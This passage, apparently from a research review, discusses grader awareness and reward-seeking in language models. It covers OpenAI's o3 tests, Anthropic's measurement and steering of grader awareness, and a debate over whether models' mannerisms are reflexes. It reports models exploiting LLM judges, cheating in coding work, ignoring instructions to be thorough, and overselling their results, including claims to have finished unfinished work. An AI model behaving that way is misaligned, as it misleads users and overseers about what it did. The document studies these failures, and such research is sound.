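Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may think about its grader and then act on other values. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned about a growing range of possible rewards, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

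The definition of metagaming is also hard to apply. Someone who asks for a report may want the model to think about how readers will judge it, which makes that thinking part of the task. People often don't state this, so a model may have to reason about who wrote the request and why before it can tell what the task includes, and some of that reasoning would itself count as metagaming.

### Suppressing awareness of the grader

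Anthropic has looked for grader awareness in models' internal activity as well as in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a figure from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report it published with that model. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

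Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Nominal awareness means only that the model notes that a grader exists, while exploitative awareness means that it considers how the grader will interpret what it does. A student can likewise know that an essay will be marked without writing to please the marker.

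To measure both kinds of grader awareness, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from the model's text in each coding episode. It used a tool developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to put the model's internal activity at those tokens into words. A Claude model then read the descriptions and classified whether they showed grader awareness, and which kind.

Most of the awareness was nominal. Both nominal and exploitative awareness were more common in coding environments where Anthropic thought the model was likely to exploit an LLM judge, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Both also increased over training, but nominal awareness increased more. The model rarely wrote any of this down, and a monitor that read only its written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

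Anthropic checked the tool's descriptions against a simpler measure. It recorded the model's internal activity after a phrase about an assistant writing code, then after similar phrases that added that a grader would score the code. The difference gives a direction in that activity that should correspond to grader awareness. Episodes that the tool had marked as showing grader awareness also tended to lie further along this direction.

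Anthropic then pushed the model's activity the opposite way as it worked, a technique called steering. It did this in the environments with a high risk of exploitation, and kept the push weak enough to have little effect on the quality of the output. Three habits became less common in the text that users would see:

- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls that needed flagging
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
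- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

Meta's team had noticed similar declarations in Llama 4 Maverick. The steered model also earned a lower reward for its behaviour, which suggests the graders had been rewarding these habits. Anthropic saw little change in the solutions' content or approach, although it did not measure this.

This is the closest available test of whether a model's prose depends on its grader. If the habits had been completely automatic, suppressing the model's awareness of the grader should not have affected them. But the result does not show that the model was working out what its grader would reward, for two reasons.

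First, steering may have removed the mannerisms directly. Anthropic derived one of its three directions from a phrase about an assistant using a style that exploits an LLM judge. The model's training data probably included complaints about how such assistants write, so steering away from that direction could suppress the style itself, regardless of how the model represented its own grader.

Second, a reflex can depend on a cue. If training rewarded the habits mainly in episodes that looked graded, the model may have learned to produce them whenever it detected signs of grading. Making the model worse at detecting those signs would then weaken the habits, even if it never reasoned about what the grader would reward.

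Another Anthropic experiment fits this explanation. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the prompts evidently triggered the habits too. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic employees using the model for real work. Counting the three habits in those transcripts would help show whether the habits persist without grader awareness.

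Anthropic describes the effects of grader awareness as mainly superficial and does not consider them an alignment concern. It ran these experiments on a version that differed in important ways from the released model, so the released model may behave differently.

### The dispute over reflexes

These findings have contributed to a public argument about models' mannerisms in everyday use. Some users of the latest models think that odd phrasing and inflated claims are mostly reflexes. Their main evidence is that a model can agree that a mannerism is annoying, explain accurately why it fails with this reader, and then use it again. They argue that a model pursuing approval would adapt.

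They also have a plausible account of how training would produce reflexes. If an LLM judge gives higher scores for the same flourish in every answer, a policy can earn the reward by always including it. Working out what the judge rewards each time would not raise the score further. Flexible reward-seeking is useful when the route to a high score changes from task to task, as when each programming problem has different hidden tests. On this view, a model could seek reward in difficult coding tasks and still have fixed verbal habits everywhere else.

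People who give more weight to reward-seeking cite the measurements on o3, whose behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. They add that models also cheat in ordinary coding work, not only in artificial tests. One person's experience of a helpful model is weak evidence either way, because people use these models for very different tasks.

A user's complaint, though, is not direct evidence about the grader. Those who think the habits are reflexes can answer that a judge who read the whole conversation would lower the score because of the complaint, so a reward-seeking model should expect the penalty and drop the habit. Whether the score would fall depends on what the judge checks. A judge that rates how satisfied the user seems would probably lower it, but one that applies a criterion such as "explains its choices" might award the points however irritated the user was.

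The team deliberately chose neutral coding styles for the o3 tests, so o3 probably had no strongly rewarded habit to overcome. A verbal tic that training has reinforced across thousands of updates could be much harder to change by altering the model's beliefs.

Researchers could apply the same method to prose with few changes. They would train one copy of a model on documents in which graders penalise closing self-praise and users welcome it, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. If both copies praised themselves equally often, and the documents had changed their behaviour in some other respect, a reflex would be the better explanation. If self-praise followed the graders' supposed preference, the habit would be at least partly reward-seeking.

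Both sides accept that reinforcement learning can leave a model with unwanted habits, that models sometimes adapt to what they predict a grader will reward, and that behaviour depends on the setting. They disagree mainly about how much of a model's everyday behaviour each explanation covers. OpenAI's goblins are one of the easier cases to classify. They look more like a reflex because they spread to conversations where nothing had rewarded them.

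Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Ryan Greenblatt (April 2026), falls between the two positions. It reports that in everyday work, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. Their final reports often contained a long, uninformative list of everything they had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out or minimised what was missing. Greenblatt mostly gave the models long, difficult tasks, and expects these faults to be less common in routine programming with frequent supervision.

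Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" because the models seemed to be trying to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt thinks it was probably caused by poor incentives during reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. The post suggests that much of the behaviour, perhaps most, comes from a jumble of motives and rules of thumb that worked in training, rather than from reward-seeking. It also allows that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability.

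Greenblatt's observations are mixed evidence on whether stopping early is a reflex. Instructions to be thorough often failed because the models found excuses to ignore them, as they might if it were a reflex. But when asked directly, a model that had just claimed to be finished usually admitted that it wasn't. The models also gave excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, yet responded readily when a human only hinted at it. A simple reflex should not depend so much on who is objecting, although a model could have learned different reflexes for people and for AI reviewers.
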